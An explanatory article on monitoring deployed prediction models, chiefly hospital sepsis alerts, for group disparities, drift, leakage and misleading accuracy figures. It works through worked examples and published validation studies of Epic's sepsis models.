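# Monitoring deployed AI systems for unfairness and misleading metrics

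## What is measured before and after an AI system is released

Many AI systems in hospitals, welfare offices, banks and police forces estimate how likely it is that something is true of a person. For example, they may estimate the chance that a patient is developing sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), that a benefit claim is fraudulent, or that a borrower is about to default. Developers build such a system from past cases with recorded answers, and hold some of those cases back to check its estimates. This check, which uses stored data and affects nobody, is called an *offline test*. Hospitals and agencies usually approve a system based on the result of this test.

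Once in use, an AI system may work much worse for one group of people than for another, or it may keep scoring well on a measure that no longer reflects the result people wanted. *Post-deployment monitoring* means measuring a system's behaviour and effects once it is at least partly in use, and it is the main way to catch either problem. Few developers plan for it, at least in medicine. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release.

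### One prediction, from input to outcome

A hypothetical hospital uses software to warn nurses about sepsis. Every hour, the software uses each patient's temperature, pulse, blood results and age to produce a score between 0 and 1, which is the estimated probability of sepsis. If the score reaches a *threshold* chosen by the hospital, such as 0.3, the system flags the patient and messages a nurse. The nurse may examine the patient, or may ignore the message because it is the ninth that shift. A doctor may order antibiotics. Days later, someone enters a diagnosis in the record, and the patient recovers or does not. In other settings, a system may act on a flag without human involvement, as when a benefits system suspends a payment.

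An offline test covers the start of this chain and part of its end. Developers run stored inputs through the model, apply the threshold, and compare the flags with the *label*, the recorded answer they trained the model to predict. The test does not measure whether the nurse acted, whether antibiotics came sooner, or whether the patient lived.

That shortcut rests on an assumption explained in *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning. The standard mathematics treats a population as a fixed distribution over pairs of features and outcomes, so acting on a prediction cannot change the outcome. In practice, people often act on predictions in order to change the outcome. If a school learns that a student is likely to drop out and helps them, the student may stay, and a prediction that was right when the school received it is recorded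 as a mistake.

People can also act on good predictions unequally. In *Bias and Fairness*, Rodolfa, Saleiro and Ghani imagine a hiring manager who trusts a screening model when it rejects women and overrides it when it rejects men. They also imagine an unbiased model that identifies people at risk of diabetes for a treatment that works much better in people of one genetic background. The disparity in diabetes could still widen, and testing the model alone would not reveal either problem.

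The results of an offline test describe the period its data came from, and they can go out of date because of *drift*, a change over time in a system's inputs, in the relation between inputs and outcomes, or in the resulting performance. Dolin and colleagues distinguish three changes in the data. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but what they imply about the outcome stays the same, as when a hospital starts to serve an older population. In label shift, the condition being predicted becomes more or less common, as flu does in winter. In concept drift, the same inputs come to imply something different about the outcome, for example after doctors adopt new guidelines. Clinicians tend to check for the resulting decline manually and occasionally, using average figures that can hide a decline in one subgroup.

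### Two groups and one accuracy figure

Suppose the hospital tested its alert on the stored records of 1,000 patients, 800 from group A and 200 from group B. The *base rate*, the share of patients who had sepsis, was 10% in each group. A *confusion matrix* is a table that counts patients by whether the system flagged them and whether they were labeled as having sepsis. In the table below, the upper rows give these counts, and the lower rows give the measures calculated from them.

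| | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, flagged (true positives) | 72 | 10 | 82 |
| Sepsis, not flagged (false negatives) | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| No sepsis, flagged (false positives) | 36 | 18 | 54 |
| No sepsis, not flagged (true negatives) | 684 | 162 | 846 |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 86.0% | 92.8% |
| Sensitivity | 90.0% | 50.0% | 82.0% |
| False positive rate | 5.0% | 10.0% | 6.0% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | 66.7% | 35.7% | 60.3% |
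| Flag rate | 13.5% | 14.0% | 13.6% |

Group B's accuracy is the share of all its patients whom the system classified correctly, 172 (10 + 162) of 200. Its *sensitivity* is the share of patients with sepsis whom the system flagged, 10 of 20. Its *false positive rate* is the share of patients without sepsis whom the system wrongly flagged, 18 of 180. Its *PPV* is the share of flagged patients who had sepsis, 10 of 28. Its flag rate is the share of all patients whom the system flagged, 28 of 200.

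A buyer who saw only the 92.8% would probably be content. Yet the alert misses half of the sepsis cases in group B and a tenth of those in group A, and the overall figure barely registers this because group A supplies four patients in five. (Twenty cases is a small number. The 95% confidence interval for group B's sensitivity runs from about 27% to 73%, though even its upper end is well short of 90%.)

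Accuracy can also make a system look better than it is when the condition is rare. A hospital that flagged nobody would be right about 90% of these patients, which is higher than the alert's 86% accuracy in group B. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) points out that the rarer the condition, the more accurate flagging nobody becomes. The paper also explains why sensitivity and PPV serve different needs. Sensitivity is calculated among patients who have the condition, and nobody knows who they are when the alert goes off. PPV is calculated among flagged patients, whom the nurse can identify, but it also depends on the base rate and so can differ between wards that use the same software.

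### What AUC and calibration add

Every figure in the table depends on the threshold. With a lower one, the alert would catch more sepsis and raise more false alarms. Van Calster and colleagues argue that the threshold should be based on the decision at stake rather than on a statistical optimum. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. The usual threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries considered thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable.

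Among 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, the 10% threshold flagged 414 with a malignancy and 164 without. Its sensitivity was therefore 95% and its PPV 72%. Accuracy was only 79%, mostly because the threshold was chosen to tolerate false positives.

Two other measures describe the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. One is *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen woman with cancer has a higher score than a randomly chosen woman without it. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect ranking gives 1, and ADNEX reached 0.91. But AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave AUC unchanged, while even a woman at extremely high risk would fall below the threshold for advanced surgery.

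*Calibration* is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 should have the condition. ADNEX did less well on this measure. Its probabilities added up to about 353 cancers, but there were 434. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan warn that a score can be well calibrated for a whole population but badly calibrated for a group within it, which matters for fairness. Calibration also doesn't show what will happen to a particular person with a given score.

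In the journal version of their survey, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), Van Calster and colleagues review 32 measures. They consider it essential to report AUC, a calibration plot, a plot of the scores for cases and non-cases, and a measure of clinical utility, which weighs false alarms against the benefit of true detections. They stress that good AUC and calibration alone do not justify using a model to guide decisions.

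### Measures of fairness and the harms they track

A *fairness gap* is the difference between two groups on a chosen measure, so whoever chooses the measure also decides which inequality it will reveal. Researchers have proposed dozens of fairness criteria, which Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan reduce to three basic kinds. For a yes-or-no flag, these amount to equal flag rates, equal error rates and equal predictive value.

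Demographic parity, or equal flag rates, compares how often a system flags people in each group, and so how it distributes a benefit or burden. Yan, Piech and colleagues (2021), in slides for a Stanford course, use the term allocation harm for a system that unequally extends or withholds opportunities, resources or information. The sepsis alert nearly passes this check, with flag rates of 13.5% and 14.0%, but misses half the cases in group B. Flag rates don't show whether the system flagged the right people. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the example of a company that hires from two groups at the same rate but chooses carefully in only one. The carelessly chosen recruits do worse, and their group acquires a bad track record. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, a guide to an open-source fairness toolkit, adds that the measure may mean little where the data reflect the world accurately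 or where the difference between groups is not unjust.

Equal error rates require the same sensitivity and the same false positive rate in each group. Comparing these rates shows which groups are most affected by the system's mistakes. Which kind of mistake matters more depends on what happens to the people the system flags. Rodolfa and colleagues advise looking at false positives when the intervention is punitive, such as denying bail, and at false negatives when it is assistive, such as a food subsidy. A sepsis alert is mostly assistive, so its most serious disparity is the 40-point gap in sensitivity.

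A serious objection to requiring equal error rates is that when base rates differ between groups, even the best possible predictor will generally make errors at different rates, so equalising them means serving some group worse than necessary. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan answer that the measure still shows who is harmed by the errors, and that publishing it gives an organisation a reason to collect better data. The objection does not apply to the sepsis alert, because its groups have the same base rate.

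Equal PPV requires that flags be correct equally often in each group. Two in three of the alert's flags are correct in group A but only about one in three in group B, and a nurse who notices this may start to ignore flags for group B. Rodolfa and colleagues illustrate the harm with a hypothetical court that jails 100 people from a group of 10,000 and 100 from a group of 30,000, of whom 10 and 30 respectively are innocent. Members of both groups run the same 0.1% risk of wrongful jailing, but 10% of the prisoners from the smaller group are innocent, compared with 30% of those from the larger. Where base rates differ, an imperfect system cannot satisfy all of these measures at once. This is how ProPublica and the maker of a risk score for US defendants could reach opposite conclusions about the score's fairness and both be right, according to University of Toronto teaching notes.

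### Unequal treatment and a metric that misses its purpose

All these comparisons except flag rates treat the label as the truth. The label is often a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that developers use in place of the one that matters. Rodolfa and colleagues mention studies of reoffending that count new arrests because nobody can count new crimes. If police watch one group more closely, arrests overstate that group's offending relative to everyone else's. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan observe that equalising error rates against such a label does no good.

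The sepsis alert can have this problem in addition to treating the groups unequally. Its label is a diagnosis that a doctor entered in the record. Suppose reviewers reread group B's charts and find ten more patients who had sepsis that no doctor recorded and the system didn't flag. These patients appear in the confusion matrix as true negatives. Counting them as false negatives lowers sensitivity in group B to 10 of 30, or 33%, and accuracy to 81%. If group A's labels are correct, the real gap in sensitivity is 57 points, but a hospital that carefully monitored the gap using recorded diagnoses would still report 40 points.

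Either failure can also occur alone. An alert might have 90% sensitivity in both groups, measured against perfectly accurate diagnoses, and still help no one because most flags arrive after a doctor has ordered antibiotics. Its sensitivity would then measure agreement with the doctor, when the hospital wanted earlier treatment. Comparing groups would not reveal this problem, since sensitivity would be the same in both. Tracking total sepsis deaths might reveal it, but could easily miss a problem confined to a fifth of the patients. Monitoring therefore needs to check outcomes as well as compare groups, and ideally to check outcomes for each group.

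### How NIST describes the state of monitoring

In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a survey of monitoring practice. The paper defines post-deployment as the period after an AI system enters at least partial working operation, so a trial on a single ward would count. It defines monitoring as any type of measurement, continuous or not, of the system and the components that interact with it directly, which excludes such things as economic trends. It sorts monitoring into six categories, which the table applies to the invented alert.

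| Category | NIST's question | What a hospital might watch |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Sensitivity after a change of laboratory equipment |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Delays in delivering alerts |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and high quality? | How often nurses dismiss alerts |
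| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Tampering with patient data |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Conformity with medical device rules |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Sepsis deaths across many hospitals |

None of the six categories is specifically about unequal treatment. The large-scale impacts category includes one workshop participant's question about how to tell whether certain groups suffer a disproportionate share of adverse events. Misleading metrics come up separately, in a discussion of organisational incentives, where participants cited Goodhart's law (a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control) and the streetlight effect (people search where data are easy to get). Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap, but a hospital that assigned each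 one to a separate team could end up with nobody responsible for either problem.

The survey began with 23 papers. In April and May 2025, NIST then held three workshops, for 33 federal staff, 26 outside experts and 157 participants in its AI Consortium. The reading list grew to 87 papers as the team followed citations and took suggestions. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme, working from notes because the sessions weren't recorded. The team did not test any monitoring methods. The survey is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but much weaker evidence of which techniques work. It also focuses more on generative AI, which produces text or images, than on risk scores like those for sepsis.

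Its central finding is that best practices, validated methods and even common terminology are "still nascent". Participants complained that it is often unclear what to monitor and how. They lacked trustworthy correct answers to compare with live outputs, and agreed limits on how far performance can drift before someone must intervene. Vendors are selling a growing range of monitoring tools, but one participant asked, "Has anyone assessed them?" Dolin and colleagues, who consider only clinical prediction and not generative AI, similarly conclude that monitoring remains an unsolved problem even for these simpler systems, where true outcomes arrive late, are expensive to obtain or never arrive. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin about a meeting of more than 400 people on incidents involving superintelligent systems, still listed monitoring and evidence collection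 among the work to be done.

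## What a good test score does and does not promise

Hundreds of US hospitals use sepsis alerts much like the one in the invented example. Many of these alerts come from Epic Systems, a company that sells electronic health record software with built-in prediction models. Outside researchers have tested both versions of Epic's sepsis model, and their results range from excellent to no better than guessing. Much of that variation comes from differences in how they calculated the score.

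### What hospitals found when they tested version 1

Epic released version 1 in 2018. It combines items from a patient's record, such as test results and medication orders, into a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 to 20 minutes. Epic developed this version on 405,000 patient encounters (individual visits or stays) and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's health system and found an AUC of 0.63. At a threshold of 6, which is within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 that involved sepsis, giving a sensitivity of 33% and a PPV of 12%. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis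 prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap between measured and claimed accuracy to Epic's label, which relied on billing codes and dated sepsis from the moment a clinician intervened.

Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team casting a wide net, and had skipped the tuning a hospital would do before using the model. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but it would also have reduced the sensitivity, which was already only 33%, and left the AUC at 0.63. Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. The researchers had also counted these 183 patients, who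 had sepsis, were flagged by the model and had not received timely antibiotics, and who amounted to one for every 38 hospitalisations flagged.

Later tests mostly agreed with the Michigan result. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies of version 1 and found an AUC of 0.65, with a confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70, entirely below Epic's range. The spread matters more than the average, since AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals in a single network. The pooled figure also represents fewer independent tests than its 922,754 patients suggest, because those nine hospitals supplied most of the data and the other two studies both came from Michigan and covered overlapping dates.

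Patel and colleagues found a pooled AUC of 0.79 for Epic's Deterioration Index, which predicts death or an unplanned transfer to intensive care. This is close to the 0.80 that Epic reported. A model with a middling AUC may still benefit patients. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) describes a study that found 18% lower mortality when hospitals used this index to call a response team automatically.

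### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic began work on a replacement, version 2, in February 2021 and released it in 2022. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* explains that Epic also adopted a newer definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3. Under this definition, a patient has sepsis if they have worsening organ function and signs of suspected infection, usually orders for a culture and antibiotics. Hospitals can also tune version 2 by retraining it on their own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

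Wong, Currey and colleagues tested version 2 of the model on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, after each system had tuned it (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). To compare the sites, they found the threshold at each one that gave the model 60% sensitivity.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
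| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Base rate | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Version 2 beat version 1 at every site, on every measure and at every threshold. On the same encounters, version 1 had AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84 and PPVs from 7% to 14%. The researchers also audited fairness by comparing AUCs and typical scores by age, sex, race and ethnicity. They found that performance followed each group's base rate, with no major departures.

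The thresholds in the table differ so much that one hospital's setting is a poor guide to another's. If Michigan had copied MetroHealth's threshold of 35, the alert would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. Wong and colleagues suspect that the model does better with infections patients arrive with than with those that develop during a complicated stay. That would explain its weaker results at Michigan and Oregon, where the data came only from large specialist centres.

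The 60% figure also excludes some patients. Epic advises ignoring scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. This removed 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If those cases count as missed, the alert caught about 42% of the sepsis cases there (60% of the remaining 70%).

### Why most alerts are false

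At Michigan, version 2 had an AUC of 0.82, but about seven in eight of the encounters it flagged did not involve sepsis. This happened because the base rate of sepsis was low.

Take 10,000 Michigan encounters. With a base rate of 4.1%, 410 of them involve sepsis and 9,590 do not. At 60% sensitivity, the model flags 246 of the 410. Its *specificity*, the share of patients without the condition whom it correctly leaves unflagged, is 83%, so it wrongly flags the other 17% of the 9,590, or about 1,630. Of its 1,876 flags, 246 are correct, which is 13%. In general:

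PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

If half of the encounters involved sepsis, the same model would flag 3,000 of 5,000 patients with sepsis and 850 of 5,000 without it, and its PPV would be 78%. Developers sometimes build test sets with equal numbers of cases and non-cases, because there would otherwise be too few cases of a rare condition to learn from. A buyer should ignore a PPV from a test like that, or recalculate it with the local base rate.

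A flag multiplies the odds that a patient has the condition by the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. This factor is about 3.5 at Michigan (0.60 ÷ 0.17), 5 at Oregon and 15 at MetroHealth. A flag is therefore stronger evidence at MetroHealth than at Oregon, but MetroHealth has the lower PPV (20% against 26%) because sepsis is less than a third as common there. A hospital that chose between models on AUC alone could easily expect MetroHealth to have the higher PPV.

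By the same formula, Michigan's false positive rate would have to fall from 17% to about 2.6%, with sensitivity unchanged, for half of its flags to be correct.

Sensitivity and specificity often change with the base rate, but the calculation treats them as fixed. A hospital with more sepsis usually has sicker patients in general, and patients who are very ill for other reasons are harder to tell apart from those with sepsis.

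### One AUC per patient and another per prediction

A model that updates every 15 minutes can produce hundreds of scores during one hospital stay, and researchers must decide how to combine them into a single AUC. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) calculated the AUC in two ways from the same 31,951 hospitalisations, 1,049 of them with sepsis, at the Tufts Medicine hospitals around Boston. Version 2 of the model was running silently at the time, so no clinician saw its scores.

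The usual method gives each hospitalisation one score. For patients who developed sepsis, the researchers took the highest score in the eight hours before it began. For everyone else, they took the highest score of the whole stay. This gave an AUC of 0.86. At a threshold of 25, the PPV was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one.

They then evaluated the predictions hour by hour, as a clinician would see them. Starting two hours after admission, they took each patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. They calculated an AUC for every hour of the stay and averaged these, giving more weight to hours with more patients. The AUC fell to 0.62 and the PPV to 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. Finally, they muted alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do to spare staff repeated alerts. The AUC fell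 to 0.53, barely better than guessing.

A hypothetical patient's score rises above 25 for half an hour at 9 p.m. and again at 4 a.m., and sepsis begins at 9 a.m. The per-patient method uses only scores from the eight hours before onset, so it counts the 4 a.m. score as a success and leaves out the 9 p.m. alert. The hourly method counts the 9 p.m. alert as a false alarm and the 4 a.m. alert as correct. With muting, the 9 p.m. alert silences the system until 5 a.m., so nobody receives the 4 a.m. alert.

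The per-patient figure is inflated because the choice of score depends on knowing how the stay ended. Researchers can discard a sepsis patient's early false alarms only because they know when sepsis began, which a nurse responding to an alarm does not. Differences in length of stay inflate the figure further. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with it, which left little time for a false alarm. Tuttle and colleagues conclude that the resulting AUC does not correspond to any coherent clinical decision.

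The hourly method is also partly arbitrary, as the researchers acknowledge. Under an eight-hour window, an alert twelve hours before sepsis counts as wrong, even though a nurse might have found it useful. This rule probably explains some of the drop to 0.53. Even so, the per-patient AUC measures something narrower, roughly whether patients who develop sepsis tend to reach higher scores than those who don't.

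Other researchers who calculated version 2's AUC per prediction got much higher values. Wong and colleagues found 0.75 to 0.85 across their four systems, looking 12 hours ahead. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found 0.84 over eight hours at Mass General Brigham, another Massachusetts hospital group. None of these papers explains the gap with Tufts, but their methods differ in several ways.

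Tufts used Epic's general model, while the other hospitals had trained it on their own patients. Tufts also compared patients only with others at the same hour of their stay. If researchers pool predictions from all hours, as the other two groups appear to have done, the model's test score also rises when it predicts higher risk soon after arrival, when sepsis is most common. (At Tufts, 72% of cases began within 12 hours.) Tufts also excluded the earliest cases by starting its analysis two hours after admission. Finally, the Tufts researchers measured organ function with a shorter checklist, qSOFA, so they may have counted somewhat different patients as having sepsis.

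The timing method probably explains much of the difference. If the general model were simply much worse, its per-patient AUC should have been lower too, but at 0.86 it falls in the middle of the four-system range. Settling this would require running both calculations on one hospital's data. The studies do agree on the result that matters most to staff. In the four systems, only 3% to 5% of individual predictions above the threshold were followed by sepsis within 12 hours, close to the 4% at Tufts.

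The length of the time window can change a result just as much. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) studied version 1 in Houston, where it raised an alert in 7,183 encounters. Sepsis followed within six hours in 7.6% of them. Counting sepsis at any time during the stay raised this share, the PPV, to 31% for the same alerts. But in half of the encounters in that 31%, the alert appeared after sepsis began.

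### Inputs that leak the answer

A late alert can still improve a test score, and some models score well mainly because their alerts come late. *Leakage* occurs when a model's inputs contain information that would not be available, or would no longer be useful, when someone needs the prediction. In version 1, the likely source was treatment. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, the order enters the record, and the model, which uses antibiotics as an input, raises its risk score.

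In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested for this using 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan. They calculated the AUC three times, discarding more of the later predictions each time.

| Predictions included | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
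| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (lactate in the blood rises when organs are short of oxygen). In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. Even a test that counts only predictions made before that point therefore lets the model use evidence that a doctor already suspected sepsis. On predictions made before any of these orders, version 1 ranked patients no better than chance.

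Leakage may not explain the whole drop, because early predictions are also based on less data. To check this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no clinicians' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, a drop of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for version 1. On this rough comparison, more than half of version 1's decline came from early prediction being harder, and the rest from that model's dependence on what doctors had already done.

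Version 2 seems largely free of the problem. When Wong and colleagues moved the cut-off to the first sign that a clinician had recognised sepsis, AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 at each site. Dutta and colleagues found no decline when they used the first blood culture or the first intravenous antibiotics as the cut-off. Using the first lactate test lowered the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75, but the proportion of correct flags improved, so the restriction may have changed which patients they were comparing as well as the information available to the model.

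A warning that comes before a patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis can still come after clinicians would have started treatment. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians who read descriptions of real cases would have started antibiotics an average of seven hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. Version 2's median lead time ranged from about two to ten hours, depending on the site.

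### New clinics, cameras and patients

Stored test data often come from better conditions than the system will meet later. A well-known early example is Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, from photographs of the eye. It performed about as well as specialists on stored photographs. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues then observed nurses using it in 11 clinics in Thailand.

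Many of the nurses had to take photographs in rooms they couldn't darken properly. The system rejected about a fifth of the images as too poor to grade, and clinics told those patients to see a specialist elsewhere. Slow internet connections also delayed results. These problems don't contradict the offline score, which applied to photographs good enough to grade, but the clinics needed to screen everyone who came in.

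A model may also be used on people who differ from those in its training data, as happened with Amsterdam's welfare fraud model. The Houston emergency departments served people who were mostly Hispanic (59%) or Black (26%) and had lower incomes, probably unlike the patients in Epic's original data. Version 1 flagged only 15% of sepsis cases there in the six hours before onset, and the median warning was 0 minutes. Ostermayer and colleagues think racial differences most likely contributed to this poor performance.

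Their evidence for this is weak, because they didn't compare the model's performance between racial groups. They also tested the model against Sepsis-3, which Epic had not used to build version 1, and included everyone who came to an emergency department. Any of these changes could have lowered the result. The study does show that Epic's figures were a poor guide to how the alert would work in Houston, whatever the cause.

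### Averages that hide groups

Dutta and colleagues report an overall AUC of 0.89 for version 2, based on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham. Among patients admitted to the hospital from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. These patients accounted for 4,328 of the 5,832 sepsis cases, so the overall AUC greatly overstates how well version 2 performs for most of the people the alert is meant to help.

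In this study, 70% of the patients without sepsis went home from the emergency department without being admitted. It is easy to tell someone with sepsis from someone with a sprained ankle, and most of the pairs of patients compared to calculate the AUC were probably closer to that than to two seriously ill people on a ward, who are harder to tell apart. A hospital could raise its overall AUC just by including more patients with minor injuries in the test.

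Averages can also hide differences between demographic groups, as the Tufts results by age show. Those results use the per-patient method and a threshold of 25.

| Age | Base rate | AUC | Sensitivity | False positive rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 0.7% | 0.87 | 35% | 0.8% | 23% |
| 34 to 69 | 2.7% | 0.86 | 59% | 8.9% | 16% |
| Over 69 | 7.0% | 0.75 | 67% | 32.2% | 14% |

Among the three age groups, AUC is highest for the youngest patients and lowest for the oldest, but the model misses about two-thirds of the sepsis cases in the youngest group. It ranks these patients well but gives nearly all of them low scores, so few reach the threshold. Too many older patients reach it, and about a third of those without sepsis set off a false alarm.

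The youngest group had only 54 cases, so sensitivity in that group could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 49%, still well below that of the oldest group. Because there were so few false alarms among the young, a hospital might reasonably try a lower threshold for them. Sensitivity differed less by race, ranging from 57% to 63%, but the study had only 77 cases among Black patients, so it could have missed a moderate gap.

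The four-system fairness audit would not have revealed the age problem, because it compared AUCs and typical scores instead of sensitivity at the alert threshold. Its reassuring result is good evidence that the model ranks patients about equally well within each group, after allowing for base rates, but much weaker evidence that the alert catches sepsis equally often in each group.

### Equal scores and different behaviour

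Two models can also have the same test score and behave differently in use. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained the same kinds of models repeatedly on the same data, changing little more than the random numbers that start the training. The models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. Their accuracy varied much more under new conditions, such as on photographs of the retina from a type of camera that was missing from the training data.

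The cause is called *underspecification*. Modern models have so many adjustable parts that many different settings fit the training data about equally well. Some rely on features that will still work elsewhere, while others rely on coincidences in the training data. Developers can't use the ordinary test to distinguish them, because the test data comes from the same source and contains the same coincidences. Which kind of model a developer gets is therefore a matter of chance.

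Underspecification is a separate problem from a change in patients or equipment, although such a change exposes it. If every model that fits the data lost accuracy with a new camera, the developer could at least predict the loss from any one of them. With underspecification, last year's model may have coped well with the new camera while this year's retrained version, with an identical score, does not, so a field trial of the earlier model gives little assurance about the new one.

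The usual remedy is to test the finished model under the conditions it is likely to meet, and to repeat the test after each retraining. Kamran and colleagues' work at Michigan shows the value of a more demanding test, although their two models had different inputs and so were not strictly a case of underspecification. On predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria, version 1 and the simple comparison model scored nearly the same, at 0.62 and 0.60. Only the stricter cut-off showed how much more version 1 depended on clinicians' orders.

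### Questions to ask of a reported score

For version 2, Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from its own tests at three sites. Outside studies have since found per-patient figures in the same region or higher, so there is no reason to doubt the number. A hospital considering the model would still need to ask:

- Whom did the test leave out, and how many of them had sepsis? At Michigan, the rule about first-hour blood counts excluded 30% of cases.
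- What counted as sepsis? Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same scores and got AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94.
- Does the AUC compare whole stays or individual predictions, and how far ahead did the researchers look?
- How good were the predictions made before anyone ordered a test or treatment?
- At the threshold the hospital would use, what are the sensitivity and false positive rate? What PPV do they give with the hospital's own base rate?
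- What are the same figures for each group of patients, and how many true cases is each one based on?
- Did the developer test the exact model the hospital will run, after any tuning, on data from similar equipment?

Few vendors can answer all of these questions for a hospital they have never worked with. Patel and colleagues recommend that hospitals first run a model without showing clinicians its output, which lets the hospitals find most of the answers themselves. Mass General Brigham did this with version 2 for five and a half months in 2024. At the threshold that best balanced sensitivity against false alarms, the model would have flagged 36% of patients admitted from the emergency departments, and four out of five of those flags would have been wrong.

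## Checking that the predicted target stands for what matters

A hospital that got good answers to all these questions would still know only how well the model predicts its label. A model can predict its label equally well for every group and still be unfair, because the label may relate differently to the real target in each group. The best-known case is a score that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Its developer trained it to predict spending, and health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients.

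### Why tests against the label miss the problem

Any label can be written as:

label = target + error

The target is what the organisation cares about, such as how much care a person needs. The error is the recorded label minus the target. For a yes-or-no label, a true case counts as 1 and a non-case as 0, so a case of sepsis that no doctor recorded has an error of −1.

Suppose two groups of 500 people have the same mix of needs, with 100 people in each group at each of five levels. People in group A get all the care they need, so spending on them equals their need. People in group B struggle to get appointments, so spending on each of them is $2,000 below their need. A model predicts everyone's spending perfectly, and a support programme accepts anyone whose predicted spending is $10,000 or more.

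| Care needed per year | Score in group A | Score in group B |
|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | $4,000 | $2,000 |
| $6,000 | $6,000 | $4,000 |
| $8,000 | $8,000 | $6,000 |
| $10,000 | $10,000 (accepted) | $8,000 |
| $12,000 | $12,000 (accepted) | $10,000 (accepted) |

The model predicts its label, spending, to the dollar in both groups, and it identifies everyone who costs $10,000 or more with no false positives. But 200 people in each group need at least $10,000 of care, and the programme accepts all 200 from group A and only 100 from group B.

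The same reasoning works for imperfect models. If a model is calibrated on its label in both groups, people with the same score have the same average label, whichever group they belong to. It follows that, at any given score:

average target in B − average target in A = average error in A − average error in B

In the example, the right-hand side is 0 − (−$2,000) = $2,000, so a person in group B needs $2,000 more care than a person in group A with the same score.

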